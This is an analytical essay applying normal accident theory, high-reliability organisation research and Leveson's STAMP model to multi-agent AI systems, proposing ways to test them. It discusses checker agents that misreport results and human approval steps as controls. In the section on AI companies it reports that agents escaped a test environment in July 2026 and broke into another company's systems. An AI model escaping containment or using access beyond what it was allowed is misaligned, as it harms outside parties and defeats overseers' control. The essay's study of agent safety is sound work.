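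The theory also predicts that added checkers will introduce failures of their own. Maas argues that Perrow's objections to backups extend to monitors and automatic fail-safes in AI systems, and that these encourage operators to trust the system too much. A checking agent might reject good work, misreport a result to the next agent or trigger an endless round of corrections. Failures that occur with the checker but not without it would support the prediction, which is wrong if there are none. Even if the prediction is right, the checker may prevent more harm than it causes, so researchers need to count both.

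Finally, tight coupling should turn small faults into large losses. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. Other agents order materials, rearrange the factory's schedule and book lorries, and the company has committed millions before its managers notice. This is a component failure accident because one agent misread the chart, and, like a dam collapse, it illustrates only the effect of tight coupling. To test the prediction, researchers can introduce the same small fault into two systems with identical agents and links, but add a delay or a human approval step before each commitment in one of them. If both systems lose about the same amount, this slack does not protect agent systems as Perrow's theory predicts.

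## High-reliability organizations: the field studies and the dispute with Perrow

In Perrow's view, the owners of a complex, tightly coupled system had little choice except to redesign it or give it up. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought there might be another way. In the mid-1980s they noticed that some organisations running very dangerous technology had far fewer serious accidents than the researchers expected, and set out to learn how. They called these high-reliability organizations, or HROs. If good organisation can make up for complexity and tight coupling on an aircraft carrier, it might do the same among connected AI agents, or in the companies that run them.

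### The Berkeley field studies

Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former US Marine attack pilot, started the project with Gene Rochlin, originally a physicist, and Karlene Roberts, a professor of organisational behaviour. They did not begin as Perrow's opponents. Bourrier's *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011) recounts that La Porte and Perrow had both served on a commission after Three Mile Island. The group's own reading suggested that organisations under such strain were bound to fail sooner or later. Their article on aircraft carriers, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), opens by granting that the idea of "normal" accidents seems well grounded in experience and theory.

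The group chose its cases because it had already judged them to be HROs, since each had met or surpassed what society demanded of it. It did not set out to draw a large sample and check which organisations qualified. It picked the air traffic control system of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the power departments of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers in peacetime, the USS *Enterprise* and the USS *Carl Vinson*. According to Bourrier, it added PG&E's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant later.

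In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that the work began with a one-day workshop aboard the *Carl Vinson*, where managers from three very different organisations found that they faced similar problems. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned in the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. They typed up their notes every few hours when the pace allowed. Formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because the researchers did not yet know what to ask. They published few other details of their methods, so for years outsiders could not easily judge how far the researchers' expectations had shaped what they noticed. *How to Hunt a Very Reliable Organization* (2011), a memoir of the fieldwork, supplied some of the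 missing details.

Carrier flight operations were the most extreme activity they studied. Rochlin and colleagues thought them so complex that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely. On paper the crew worked under a steep hierarchy, and the researchers expected a constant series of formal orders. The crew's flexibility surprised them. Routine decisions followed the hierarchy, but when the pace rose or something went wrong, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant expertise, regardless of rank. Senior managers watched and stepped in only when they saw trouble coming.

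The crews also had many backups. While one person carried out a task, a second watched, and the carriers had twenty different communication devices, from radios to telephones that needed no outside power. Crews trained continuously, which taught them technical skills and how to recognise hazards, and gave them grounds to trust one another.

Rochlin later listed criteria for the label, which Roberts reproduces. An HRO must stay reliable to be allowed to keep operating, and must also perform well. It cannot easily trade safety for output. It avoids ordinary trial and error because its first error might leave no chance to try again. Rochlin disliked the name, which suggests that an organisation has reached some absolute standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. People now often apply the term to any organisation that does risky work, which Bourrier calls a corruption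 of its original meaning. The Berkeley group, for example, never considered NASA an HRO.

### Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles

The organisational theorist Karl Weick joined the Berkeley researchers, and he and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed this work into five principles for managers in their book *Managing the Unexpected*. The examples below come from *High reliability organizations*, except the last, which is from Roberts.

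| Principle | What people should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small anomalies as possible signs of something worse | Staff at a refinery investigate pumps that keep failing |
| Reluctance to simplify | Avoid filing an odd event under a familiar, harmless heading | NASA managers broke this principle when they dismissed the foam that hit the space shuttle *Columbia*, because debris had hit earlier flights |
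| Sensitivity to operations | Keep managers in touch with the work itself | Boeing arguably broke it by moving its headquarters to Chicago, far from its engineers and factories in Seattle |
| Commitment to resilience | Be able to carry on or recover after something breaks | A power failure does not stop the flow of cooling water |
| Deference to expertise | Let the people who know most decide | In an emergency on a carrier, decisions pass to experts regardless of rank |

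The *Columbia* and Boeing examples are persuasive partly because we know how they ended. After a disaster, somebody can nearly always find a warning that managers explained away, but it is much harder to say beforehand which of a hundred anomalies deserves attention. The essay also points out that Weick and Sutcliffe give little prominence to several things that other writers on HROs stress, including redundancy, safety training and a safety executive with no responsibility for production.

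### Can organisation offset complexity and coupling?

Perrow argued that tight coupling requires central direction, that complex interactions require local freedom, and that an organisation can hardly have both. According to Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, HRO researchers answer that the centre sets the premises of decisions, such as priorities, procedures and training, and people on the spot decide for themselves. Because everybody reasons from the same premises, their decisions should fit together without anyone waiting for orders.

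Relying on shared premises works only if the premises are right. The operators at Three Mile Island cut the flow of water because they had been trained to, and more training of the same kind would have made the mistake more likely. In Perrow's terms, shared premises are a common-mode connection, since one bad lesson affects everyone who has learnt it.

The two sides disagree about redundancy for a similar reason. HRO researchers rely on a second person or channel to catch what the first one misses. Perrow's side replies that both may depend on the same thing, and Haavik gives the example of *Challenger*'s two rubber seals, which were exposed to the same cold. How much a second observer on a flight deck helps therefore depends on whether he sees or knows something the first does not.

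It is also unclear whether HRO practices offset tight coupling or simply loosen it. Spare people and channels are slack, which Perrow counts as a sign of loose coupling, so an organisation that became safer by adding them would support his theory. Good safety records in two of the Berkeley cases, air traffic control and power grids, are weak evidence against a theory about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow put air traffic control near the middle of his chart, and Leveson calls it loosely coupled. He put power grids among the linear systems. Diablo Canyon is a fairer test, and so are the carriers, which combine aircraft with nuclear reactors.

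### Sagan's near misses

Perrow and the Berkeley group already disagreed, but Bourrier credits the political scientist Scott Sagan with launching the controversy. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan described HRO theory as optimistic and Perrow's as pessimistic, and asked which better fitted the history of American nuclear weapons. No American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear detonation, which seems to support HRO theory, so Sagan examined the near misses.

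One incident happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

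The episode resembles the start of a system accident in Perrow's sense, because a false alarm and a wiring fault combined in a way nobody had foreseen. The wiring was faulty, so the episode does not meet the stricter standard that every component worked. An HRO researcher could point to the officer in the car, who understood the problem and acted in time. Any near miss includes both a dangerous interaction and a recovery, so one case is not enough to choose between the theories. Sagan had evidence from a series of near misses, and evidence that political pressure and bureaucratic interests kept the military from learning what it should have. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better.

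### The exchange between La Porte and Perrow

La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never claimed that organisations could abolish accidents. The group's writings largely support this. In the carrier article, they had accepted that accidents were to be expected in such work, and in 1993 Rochlin wrote that the researchers were judging how well people managed a demanding technology, not measuring them against an absolute standard. Schulman (2021), another member of the group, still described error in hazardous organisations as a possibility, "if not an ongoing fact of life".

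Perrow holds that nobody can reduce the risk of a system accident to zero, while the Berkeley group holds that some organisations reduce it much further than others. Both claims could be true, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about policy. Perrow wanted to abandon some of the most dangerous technologies, but a low enough risk might justify keeping them.

Perrow saw little value in combining the theories. In 2009 he commented on an attempt to reconcile them by considering how systems change over time. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), the published reply, lists his objections. According to the reply, he argued that misuse of bureaucratic power could explain some accidents, that normal accidents would happen whether or not an organisation followed HRO practices, and that HRO theory could not explain them. He also argued that complexity and coupling did not depend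 on the time of operation. His opponents are reporting that last point, so he may have put it more carefully, but it fits poorly with his own accounts, in which air traffic control became more loosely coupled over the years and the captain of the *Torrey Canyon* tightened the coupling on a single voyage.

Perrow's claim that normal accidents happen regardless of HRO practices is hard to test. If a well-run organisation has a system accident, Perrow's supporters can call it inevitable, and HRO researchers can say that the organisation's practices must have slipped. If it has none, HRO researchers can credit its practices, and Perrow's supporters can answer that it has not run long enough to have one. Bourrier says that the Berkeley group was interested in organisations with fewer normal accidents than the theory predicted. But Perrow never predicted a rate for aircraft carriers or air traffic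 control, so nobody can tell whether they had fewer than predicted.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a type of plant averages one system accident per 200 years of operation, and that good management makes no difference. If 100 such plants each ran for 20 years, about 90 would have no accident. Researchers could choose four of the 90, spend years inside them and find admirable routines in all four. They would still have no evidence that the routines prevented accidents, because the plants that had accidents might have had the same routines.

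Roberts acknowledges that most HRO research still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning researchers pick organisations according to the result they want to explain. To find out which practices matter, they would need to compare similar organisations with good and bad records, or follow organisations that adopt a practice at different times. The Berkeley studies can show that a crew is able to shift authority quickly without confusion, which Perrow had thought very difficult, but not how much safer this makes the ship.

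Chance is a less plausible explanation where accidents are common enough to count. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. A fall that large must have causes other than chance, which may include better aircraft and less flying as well as better organisation. The figures also show that the Navy had many accidents before it became reliable.

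Air traffic control also developed slowly. In the 1930s, according to Roberts, controllers tracked flights with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, had no direct radio link to the aircraft and telephoned controllers at other centres. She says all the organisations took many years to reach the performance the group observed. The researchers knew little about those years and studied only how the organisations worked at the time of the fieldwork. They may have recorded some habits that no longer served any purpose, and they could not tell which changes had improved the organisations' performance.

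Roberts is also concerned that the group studied parts of organisations. PG&E ran the nuclear plant that the group took as a model of reliability and also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010. Roberts lists the explosion among cases in which organisations failed to operate reliably. Good practice in one division evidently does not always spread to others, which matters for any AI company that points to an excellent security or safety team as evidence about the whole firm.

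### Building HRO principles into agents

HRO research could apply to AI in two ways. A company could behave as an HRO, with staff who look for trouble, report it and let experts decide what to do. Engineers could also organise the agents themselves on HRO principles, for example by having them check one another or hand over control in an emergency. A company could do either without the other.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose a design of the second kind. They work for Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, and cite HRO theory and quality control in manufacturing as their inspirations. Their system splits a job into small steps, gives each step to several agents running on different language models and keeps the most common answer. When the vote is close, it asks more agents. They calculate that if each agent gets 5 per cent of steps wrong and the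 errors are independent, a vote among five agents gets 0.11 per cent wrong. Expanding the vote to as many as 13 agents would reduce errors to 3.4 per million, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma.

The connection with HRO theory is weak. Patel and colleagues cite Weick and Sutcliffe and mention redundancy, cross-checking and preoccupation with failure, but they mainly build redundancy, which is not one of the five principles. Voting also works against one of those principles, deference to expertise. On a carrier, the person who understands the problem takes over even if the others disagree, whereas the only agent to spot a problem is outvoted four to one.

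As with checkers that share a blind spot, the calculation depends heavily on whether the agents' errors are independent. If a tenth of each agent's errors were shared by all the models, at least 0.5 per cent of steps, or 5,000 per million, would go wrong however many agents voted. Patel and colleagues do analyse correlated errors, and using models from different developers should reduce the shared fraction.

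Patel and colleagues also tried the system on financial documents, customer support and contracts, and report that it was 14,700 times more reliable than a single agent. Dividing 5 per cent by 3.4 per million gives almost exactly that number, so the figure seems to be calculated from the assumed error rate and the target. At 3.4 errors per million, one error would be expected in about 300,000 checked steps. Even a confirmed improvement would be evidence only for voting, since the design does not isolate any other HRO practice. The voters answer separately, so voting adds spare capacity without adding many interactions. In Perrow's terms, it affects coupling more than complexity.

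Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, argue more broadly that engineers should borrow from research on human organisations. They cite Weick and Sutcliffe for resilience, one item in a list that includes trust and the division of labour. They do not assume that what works for people will work for agents, which have no human experience and do not reliably keep to their assigned roles over a long exchange. They also give a definition that researchers could use in a test. A principle H is "constructive" for a system S if it does better than a baseline principle H₀ on average over a set of tasks T:

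E_T[R(S; H)] > E_T[R(S; H₀)]

Here R is whatever performance measure the researchers choose. They could run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a rule that gives control to the best-informed agent. Xian and colleagues call their accounts of organisational principles preliminary, and the inequality describes what a test would have to show, not the result of one. An average may also be the wrong thing to compare. HROs are supposed to prevent rare, very large losses, and a rule that improved a thousand ordinary runs but made one disaster worse could still pass the test.

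Some of the principles would need rethinking before anyone could test them. Copies of one model have the same training, so deferring to expertise can only mean deferring to the copy with the best information. Reluctance to simplify is hard to maintain when agents send one another summaries, because every summary leaves something out. An agent told to be preoccupied with failure might raise so many warnings that people stop reading them, much as the operators at Three Mile Island turned off some of their alarms.

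### AI companies and the normalization of deviance

The organisations the Berkeley researchers studied had several advantages that AI companies may lack. Their technology changed slowly enough for people to master it, and they had years to train their staff. They could afford spare people and checks. By the time the researchers arrived, the organisations could learn a great deal from small errors, without waiting for a large accident.

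AI developers lack a stable technology. They replace models within months, and what an operator learns about how one model fails may not apply to the next. The companies are also young. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, observe that no frontier laboratory is much more than a decade old, whereas Boeing had about five decades of experience with the 737 when it certified the 737 MAX, two of which then crashed.

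Engineers can put an agent through the same simulated emergency thousands of times, far more than any flight crew could manage, though they can rehearse only situations that somebody thought to simulate. The people who supervise agents have much less opportunity for long training, because nobody can have ten years' experience with a system that is six months old. Spare agents are cheap, but delaying a release to investigate an anomaly can make a company lose its lead over a competitor. Rochlin's criterion that an organisation cannot easily trade safety for output does not describe most AI companies well.

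Learning without large accidents is the advantage that AI companies can most easily reproduce. They can let agents fail in a closed test environment, study the logs and try again. But the environment has to stay closed, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from one and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. People must also notice small failures and treat them as important, and Barkett and colleagues doubt that AI companies will keep doing so.

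Their argument uses the idea of normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the *Challenger* launch. It describes how people come to accept a breach of safety norms because nothing bad has happened yet. In the years before the accident, engineers had openly recorded erosion of the seals in the booster rockets, and each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the cold could make the seals fail. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but the engineers found that they now had to prove this one unsafe. The managers who overruled them were experienced and sincerely believed that the shuttle would be all right.

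Long runs of success lead people to relax. This is a particular difficulty for HROs, because the Berkeley group chose them for their records of success. Preoccupation with failure is meant to keep people from relaxing, but it is hardest to maintain when failures are rare.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift and find all four in AI development. Production pressure makes a safety evaluation seem like an obstacle if it might delay a release. False assurance develops when a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, which makes both the model and the tests seem sound. The ordinary division of labour keeps safety researchers' concerns from the people who decide on a release, an effect Vaughan called structural secrecy. Independent oversight is weak because companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. Similarly, Boeing employees acting on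 behalf of the FAA did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes similar conditions across the information technology industry, including permanent rush work and cultures of "no bad news", and recommends that companies reward habitual critics.

The historical evidence has the opposite selection bias to the Berkeley studies. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters (*Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX), so their cases cannot show how many organisations display the same four mechanisms without having a disaster. They acknowledge this, and also that for AI companies "consistency is not proof". The resignations of safety researchers and companies' repeated revisions of their safety policies are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. AI companies are also much more aware of their risks than NASA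 or Boeing were at a comparable stage, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

They suggest telling drift from learning by comparing successive versions of each company's safety policy and noting what happened shortly before each change, though they have not yet tried this. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety findings and clarify or strengthen the thresholds at which precautions apply. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive. The results could be hard to interpret, because the release of a powerful new model may bring a safety finding and a competitive threat in the same week.

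Normalization of deviance does not depend on complexity or coupling. Perrow did not count *Challenger* as a system accident, and a company with a single simple agent could drift in the same way. But drift can tighten loose coupling. Suppose a manager has to approve every payment an agent proposes. After 500 approvals without a problem, the company may decide the step wastes time and let the agent pay suppliers directly. The agent has not changed, but nobody can now stop a wrong payment before it goes out.

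## Accident records and the objection from systems engineering

Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with accident records and found a poor match. If complexity and tight coupling make accidents inevitable, industries that combine the two might be expected to have the worst records. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial aircraft rarely crash. Oil refineries, chemical plants and mines have many accidents, although he classed most manufacturing as linear and loosely coupled and placed mining fairly low on the chart.

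Some of these counterexamples are weaker than they look. Perrow listed chemical plants separately from other manufacturing, in the dangerous quadrant, and *Book Review* notes that his book also covers refinery accidents. A bad record at refineries therefore fits his chart. A draft chapter from the European Union's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reports that severe chemical accidents are far more frequent in oil and gas than in any other industry worldwide, despite decades of investment in its technology. Deaths in mines count against his chart only if they came from unforeseen interactions, and a falling roof can kill without one.

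Perrow's general defence is that his theory concerns the kind of accident, not the number. Low rates may also reflect effort. Airlines and regulators work much harder to prevent crashes than a post office works to prevent lost parcels, so raw accident rates don't show how dangerous each system would be if everyone took equal care. But if accident rates cannot count against the theory, they cannot support it either. Its supporters would need different evidence, such as the share of each industry's accidents that came from unforeseen combinations of failures.

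### Hazards, designs and circular reasoning

Leveson and colleagues think the chart fails partly because it compares unlike things. Engineers define risk by both the likelihood of an event and its consequences, but the chart covers only likelihood, since Perrow considered the scale of harm separately. Perrow regarded processes that transform materials as dangerous, but thought bakeries, which also transform materials, were safe because their interactions are linear. Leveson and colleagues reply that a bakery full of complex interactions would still be very unlikely to explode, because baking doesn't involve enough energy.

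Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow rates whole industries, even though engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled each design will be. Perrow's own account of Three Mile Island supports this objection. The plant's steam generators could boil dry much faster than those of other designs, but his chart puts all nuclear plants in the same place. Leveson and colleagues suggest that he generalised from American nuclear power, where one basic design had long prevailed. They add that he was wrong to put space missions in the dangerous quadrant, because spacecraft designers prefer conservative, loosely coupled designs. This claim is hard to reconcile with their example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose engines shut down as soon as the software misread a signal from the legs.

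A further problem is that Perrow may have inferred each system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents, as he concedes in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. If air traffic control caused few accidents, he might have assumed that it could not be very complex or tightly coupled, and then looked for evidence of that. He wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity", because he had developed his scheme by examining these same systems. He recommended testing the scheme on systems he had not included, with more rigorous concepts. Leveson and colleagues propose scoring the features of each design directly.

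### Air traffic control

The Berkeley researchers had treated air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled system that good organisation kept safe. Leveson and colleagues answer that it is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, and limited what passes between them. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes harm. Different kinds of flight use different parts of the airspace, and onboard warning devices help keep aircraft apart.

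On this account, the good record of air traffic control doesn't refute Perrow, who never claimed that loosely coupled systems were bound to fail. It also doesn't show that good organisation can make up for tight coupling, since the system had little of it. Dulac and colleagues even say that the record seems to support Perrow. That support is modest, because well-trained staff and a system that has changed little in 30 years could also explain the record. Comparing busy sectors with quiet ones under the same rules and training would be more informative.

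The same criticism applies to aircraft carriers. The Berkeley group observed them in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft and cancel flights in bad weather. Dulac and colleagues also question how reliable carriers are, since landings on them have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities. They add that the HRO researchers described crews who knew almost everything technical about their work, whereas by Perrow's definition nobody understands a complex system that well.

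Loose coupling also affects how much freedom people on the spot can safely have, since they can safely be given the power to stop an action only where stopping cannot endanger something else. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because the sailor can only change the situation to a safe one, with little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and there have been near misses of this kind.

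### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's alternative is a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes). An engineer begins with safety constraints, conditions that must always hold. For example, the power must be off whenever the access door to a high-power source is open. Controllers, which may be people or programs, enforce these constraints by acting on the system and receiving feedback about its state. Each controller has a "process model", a picture of the system's current state. An accident happens when the controllers do not adequately enforce a constraint, whether the disturbance came from a broken part, an outside event or an interaction between working parts.

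At Three Mile Island, the constraint was that water must cover the core, and the operators enforced it by regulating the flow. The misleading light misinformed them about the relief valve, and an analyst using STAMP examines that faulty feedback as much as the stuck valve. The method also covers decisions made far from the machinery. In the Zeebrugge ferry accident, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision may have been sensible given what that person knew, but they did not know how their decisions might interact.

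Leveson and colleagues say that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers mainly one remedy, redundancy, which makes systems more complex. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. This criticism is fair to Perrow's discussion of backups but less so to his work as a whole, because *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) proposed splitting systems into units joined by monitored links, despite the inefficiency. He and Leveson agree that simpler, more loosely coupled designs are safer, but disagree about how often they are practical.

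The evidence for STAMP comes mostly from projects that applied it. In a study for NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, researchers modelled the whole organisation, from Congress down to the engineers. In the model, attempts to hurry development greatly reduced the safety of the design and improved the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because they created more rework. NASA's managers found this surprising. But the result comes from a simulation, and projects like this don't show that organisations using STAMP have fewer accidents. Like Perrow's theory, STAMP can also be made to fit almost any accident after it has happened, in this case by describing it as inadequate control. The fair way to judge the method is therefore by the hazards it finds beforehand.

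### A hazard analysis of two agents

In the earlier factory example, one agent orders air filters and another archives old entries from a shared list of orders. An engineer could adapt the steps that Leveson and colleagues describe as follows.

| Step | The two agents |
|---|---|
| State the loss and the constraint that prevents it | The company pays for filters it does not need. The number in stock and on order must stay below 1,000 |
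| Map who controls what and what feedback they get | The purchasing agent places orders and reads the list. The records agent removes entries but receives no news of deliveries. A manager writes both sets of instructions |
| Ask when each action could break the constraint | A new order could break it if an earlier one is still on its way. Archiving could lead to such an order if the goods have not arrived |
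| Look for ways each controller's picture could become false | The purchasing agent treats the list as complete, but archived orders are missing from it |
| Look for pressures that could weaken the controls over time | A cheaper supplier may deliver more slowly |

The third and fourth steps reveal the problem before anyone has thought of changing supplier, and they don't require deciding whether either agent was faulty. The ordering software could refuse any order that brings the total to 1,000, using the supplier's own records instead of the shared list. That limit would work whatever caused the extra orders. Dulac and colleagues make a similar point about lifeboats, which shipbuilders can provide without predicting every way a ship might sink.

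The method is harder to apply to a language model than to a spacecraft. An engineer can read the lander's code to find out what would make it register a touchdown, but no such code sets out how an agent works out the state of the world. The engineer can list the messages and files the agent receives, but not every way it might interpret them. The analysis also depends on somebody having thought of the loss beforehand.

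### Refineries and other statistical tests

To avoid the circularity, a test must score complexity and coupling without looking at the accidents. The best-known attempt is Frederick Wolf's work on American refineries, including *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes Wolf's complexity index. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the nodes where pipes connect or where staff monitor and control variables such as pressure. From these he estimated the largest number of states the refinery could be in. Even ten valves that can each be open or shut have 1,024 possible combinations.

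According to Sammarco, Wolf found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. This is the most direct statistical support for Perrow described here. It also answers two of Leveson's objections, because Wolf compared individual plants within one industry, with similar hazards.

Size could produce the same pattern, though. Suppose every valve leaks once in a hundred years on average and no leak interacts with anything else. A refinery with 1,000 valves will have about 10 leaks a year, and one with 3,000 will have about 30. The larger refinery also scores higher for complexity, so leaks and complexity scores would rise together even though interactions did no harm. Researchers would have to compare refineries of similar size, or count releases per valve, to separate the two explanations.

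Using total releases to measure system accidents is another difficulty, because most releases are probably not system accidents. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported that about half of the roughly 7,600 releases American refineries reported over a decade were blamed on equipment failure. A failed part can begin a system accident, so this doesn't show how many of the releases were system accidents. But Perrow's rough figures for nuclear plants imply that system accidents make up 0.5 to 1 per cent of reported events. If the same held for refineries, only about 40 to 75 of the 7,600 releases would be system accidents. A rise in total releases could easily come from other kinds of accident.

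Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, provides evidence on coupling from 70 refineries between 1993 and 1997. He found a relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its number of accidental releases (p = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong in about one in a hundred such samples). *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety* also examined 70 refineries over those years and reports the same relationship after allowing for complexity and coupling.

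Wolf suggests that tight budgets, and not only the manufacturing process, can tighten coupling. This is plausible because slack costs money. However, a refinery short of money may also put off maintenance, and then more parts will break. The result could therefore reflect either coupling or ordinary component failures that have little to do with Perrow's theory.

Sammarco's own experiment used software that controls the lights in an office. He made a more complex and a simpler version and asked 32 volunteers to carry out the same tasks on both. He discarded the answers of four who had given nearly everything top marks. In the first set of tasks, the median score for predictability was 2.42 out of 5 for the complex version and 4.38 for the simpler one. Five of his 15 measures of complexity were associated with how predictable, visible and usable people found the system. Cyclomatic complexity,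 which counts the independent paths through a network, had the strongest association.

For a network with E one-way links and N nodes, the usual formula for cyclomatic complexity is

V = E − N + 2

Five agents in a one-way chain have four links, so V = 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. If every agent can message every other, there are 20 one-way links and V = 17. Sammarco's experiment shows that engineers can calculate such scores from a design before anyone uses it, and that the scores are related to how well people understand the system. The experiment measured opinions, not accidents, and his measures covered only complexity, so it cannot show whether complexity or coupling makes systems less safe.

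### How many accidents fit the definition

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* (Hopkins, 1999) that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too vague to show which ones, and that it is wrong in some important respects. He adds that attempts to extend it with ideas about power and interest groups end up replacing it. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (Hopkins, 2001), he questions whether even the accident that prompted the theory was a normal accident. The similar valve failure at Davis-Besse and the warnings that followed it give that doubt some support.

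Perrow would accept part of this objection. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, agrees that the theory applies to very few accidents and notes that Perrow himself applied it restrictively. The theory could still be correct about those few accidents. Its vagueness is more damaging. Leveson and colleagues observe that Perrow's two kinds of accident differ only in whether they were foreseen.

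How much people can anticipate depends partly on how hard they try. Chemical engineers use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to imagine systematically what might go wrong in a plant. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) discusses the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where investigators learned that the company had studied some risks this way but not others. Its parent company, Exxon, was already analysing some of the others. An interaction can surprise the people running a plant because nobody there did the analysis.

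*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of American military software, makes a similar argument, tracing accidents to the way the armed forces buy software. In the traditional "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements first, contractors build the software, and users try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. The study examines three accidents and, as a contrast, software from the 2021 Kabul airlift that the Air Force had developed in repeated rounds. The accidents are hard tests of the study's argument because other writers had used them to illustrate Perrow's theory or its HRO rival.

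In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so the crew had to work it out by comparing readings during combat. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. There may also have been a freak interaction, in which the computer changed the airliner's tracking number and gave the old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing elsewhere. *Machine Failing* argues that designers should at least have provided an alert for changes in tracking numbers.

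During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, and an American pilot destroyed another battery after its radar locked on to him. The Patriot had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training. Perrow's theory fits the loss of one of the aircraft, a Navy F/A-18, better than it fits the other two incidents. Several radars following the same aircraft had produced "ghost tracks" of missiles that did not exist, and this problem would have been hard to discover during development.

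*Machine Failing* makes a good case that some of these accidents were foreseeable, but it doesn't show that complexity and coupling were unimportant. The paper acknowledges that a poor development process may produce a complex, tightly coupled system, in which case both explanations are true. It covers only three accidents and one success, so it also can't show how often waterfall projects turn out safely.

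The cases raise a problem for the idea of an accident without a failed component, because whether a component failed depends on how failure is defined. After the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy reported that the navigation software had worked as it should. *Machine Failing*, however, counts software as a failure if it doesn't meet its users' needs, even when it passes every technical requirement. Perrow's definition of an accident is also a problem. Leveson and colleagues point out that, taken literally, it requires damage to the system, so an event that kills hundreds of outsiders but leaves the system intact doesn't count. It would exclude the *Vincennes* case, since the ship was undamaged. Agent systems are likely to do much of their harm to customers or strangers while remaining intact themselves, so a study of them needs a definition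 based on loss.

### A fair test on agent systems

Researchers can avoid most of these problems with agent systems, because they can build many versions of one system and run each thousands of times. They should choose one task and define a loss in advance, so that every version faces the same hazard. Since Perrow's lists leave so much to judgment, two people should score each version independently before any runs. They should score its links, including shared files and common dependence on one model, separately from its slack, for example how long an action waits before it takes effect and how many actions somebody can undo.

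Different people should then classify the failures without knowing the scores. They need a written rule for separating component failures from harmful interactions, and they should report failures per task, so that a larger system doesn't look worse merely because it does more work. Perrow's theory makes a specific prediction for such a study. If R is the rate of serious interaction failures, removing slack should do more harm in a system with many links than in one with few:

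R(many links, little slack) − R(many links, ample slack) > R(few links, little slack) − R(few links, ample slack)

Suppose removing slack raises the failure rate from 1 to 4 per cent in the densely linked version and from 1 to 1.5 per cent in the other. Perrow would expect this larger increase in the densely linked version. If both rates rose by 3 points, coupling would matter, but its effect would not depend on the number of links. If neither rate changed, the test would count against both parts of the theory for that task, provided there were enough runs to detect a difference. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would probably not appear in the first thousand.

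## Case reports from automated markets, cloud services and AI agents

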